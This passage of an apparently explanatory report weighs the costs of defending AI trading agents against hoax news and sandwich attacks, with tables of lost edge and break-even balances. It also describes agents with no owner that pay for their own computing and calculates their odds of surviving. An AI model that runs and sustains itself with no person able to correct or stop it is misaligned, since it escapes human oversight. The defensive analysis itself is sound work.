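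If the $315 model bill fell 13-fold, the hardened account's break-even edge would drop by a little over 1 basis point. Even free models and data would lower it from about 15 basis points to 12. Cheaper AI also helps the people who write hoaxes and the traders competing for the same edge.

### Which defenses each kind of agent can afford

The next table compares three agents, using illustrative half-lives. The first trades on breaking news, with a half-life of 30 seconds. The second trades on slow signals, with a half-life of a week. The third does fast arbitrage, buying in one market and selling in another before prices align, with a half-life of one second.

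| Share of edge lost | Breaking news | Slow signals | Fast arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning text (0.1 seconds) | 0.2% | Almost none | 7% |
| Looking up a filing (3 seconds) | 7% | Almost none | 88% |
| Relay that adds a block (12 seconds) | 24% | Almost none | All |
| Batch auction (1 minute) | 75% | 0.01% | All |
| Second source (10 minutes) | All | 0.07% | All |
| Owner's approval (12 hours) | All | 5% | All |

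The slow agent can afford every defense on the list. If delay costs it almost nothing and the example account's other figures stay the same, it would earn about $1,550 a year, and its owner would have time to approve each trade.

The breaking-news agent can clean its text, look up filings, vary the size of its orders and cap its losses. If it adopted all of the example account's defenses, about $1,070 of its $5,000 edge would be left, which wouldn't cover its $2,500 in ordinary bills. It may also need a smaller model. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) found that small models such as FinBERT made less profit than larger ones but ran faster and more cheaply.

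The arbitrage agent doesn't read news, so hoaxes can hurt it only by moving prices. It can't wait for anything, including a language model's answer, so ordinary code has to make its trades, and the model can at most adjust the settings. Its practical defenses are spending caps and, on a blockchain, putting both halves of a trade into one transaction that fails unless both go through.

### An agent with no owner

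Some agents may have to pay for their computing from their earnings, with no person or company behind them. Such an agent can't open an account to trade stocks, because brokers have to verify their customers' identities and a program has no passport or tax number. It usually can't buy licensed news feeds either, because vendors sell them by contract. It can still read official filings, public websites and blockchain records.

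That leaves it trading on blockchains, where the example account's two largest losses occur. It can still use private relays and batch auctions because they need only a signed transaction or message. It can also still use random order sizes and wallets with limits written into a smart contract.

However, limits work less well without an owner. The agent can't safely control its own cap, and if nobody else can raise it, a cap that was sensible for a small balance may be too low for a larger one. A 24-hour hold on withdrawals only helps if someone can cancel a theft before the hold ends. A second program with its own key could cancel it, as long as that program doesn't read the messages used to trick the agent.

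Such an agent will probably also start with a small balance, so fixed costs will take a larger share of it. The table is based on the assumption that everything except running costs shrinks in proportion to the balance.

| Balance | Hardened income, running costs of $500 | Hardened income, running costs of $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | −$333 | $67 |
| $3,000 | $1 | $401 |
| $10,000 | $1,169 | $1,569 |

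With running costs of $500 a year, the agent needs about $3,000 to keep operating. Falling AI prices therefore matter far more to it than to the example account. Blockchain fees add to the difficulty because they don't shrink with the size of the order. On a $250 order, an extra fixed fee of 30 cents would take everything left after ordinary trading costs.

An agent stops running when it can't pay for computing, and nobody will top up its wallet. If it kept all its money within reach of a thief and faced a one-in-ten chance of theft each year, it would have about a 35 percent chance of lasting ten years, even if it never had a bad year of trading.

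### Whether hardening removes the edge itself

In the example account, every order has the same edge, but the best trades may be the ones that defenses delay or block. Suppose the 250 news orders each have an edge of 50 basis points and the other 750 have 10. The average is still 20, but $3,125 of the $5,000 now comes from news. If the edge on news halves every 30 seconds, waiting ten minutes for a second source leaves the account with about $1,875. That doesn't cover the $2,500 in ordinary costs, and the account would have done better to accept the risk of hoaxes.

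Evidence from large American stocks makes it unlikely that a hardened agent built on a language model covers its costs. In Wang's tests, two models earned about as much with no headlines, or with another company's headlines, as with the right ones. After earnings and forecast news about ten heavily covered stocks in 2026, prices moved 0.40 percent in the first hour, but any further move was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Trading within minutes didn't clearly help either, though that part of the data covered only one earnings season. An agent that ignores or double-checks such news therefore gives up very little.

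Some limits may improve returns when nobody is attacking. Barton and colleagues recalculated 6,400 positions as if each had closed automatically after a 2 percent loss or a 4 percent gain. The average position did 39 basis points better, mostly because the rule prevented a few very large losses, but the positions still lost money overall.

This defense of hardening also raises doubts about whether the agents make money at all. If they lose nothing by ignoring the news, they probably weren't earning anything from it, and Wang found no sign that they made money elsewhere. The objection to hardening is stronger for small stocks and new tokens, whose prices may take longer to reflect news. Hoaxes and sandwich attacks also do the most damage in those markets.

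### How long it takes to know

An owner who hardens an agent will want to know whether it worked, and trading results answer very slowly. Suppose the profit on each order has a standard deviation of 100 basis points. To detect an improvement of δ basis points with 80 percent power (an 80 percent chance of noticing a real improvement) at the usual 5 percent significance level, the owner needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 100² / δ²

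orders. For an improvement of 5 basis points, n is about 3,100, or just over three years of trading. Five points is also roughly the gap between the account's assumed edge and its break-even edge, so it would take the owner as long to learn whether the edge is big enough to live on.

That estimate is optimistic because it assumes the owner already knows the agent's average profit without the defenses. Comparing the two versions side by side would take about 6,300 orders for each. Even the simpler test would need about 7,100 orders if the standard deviation were 150 basis points, the figure used earlier for the loss limit.

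Orders placed on the same day also tend to win or lose together. Barton and colleagues found that treating trades as independent made their margins of error about 2.5 times too narrow. Their agents together placed many trades a day, so the correction for one account would be smaller. At four orders a day, the worst case is that all four always win or lose together, which would raise the number of orders needed from 3,100 to about 12,500. The owner would probably have changed the model, and attackers would probably have changed their methods, long before the agent placed that many.

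Owners can learn faster by measuring the loss that a defense is meant to prevent. To test a relay, the owner can compare each order's price with the market price at that moment, so that later moves in the asset's price don't affect the result. If that difference varies by only 10 basis points from order to order, 31 orders are enough to detect a 5-basis-point improvement. The owner can also test source checks quickly by feeding the agent invented reports in a simulation and counting how many it trades on. Neither test shows whether the agent has an edge worth defending.
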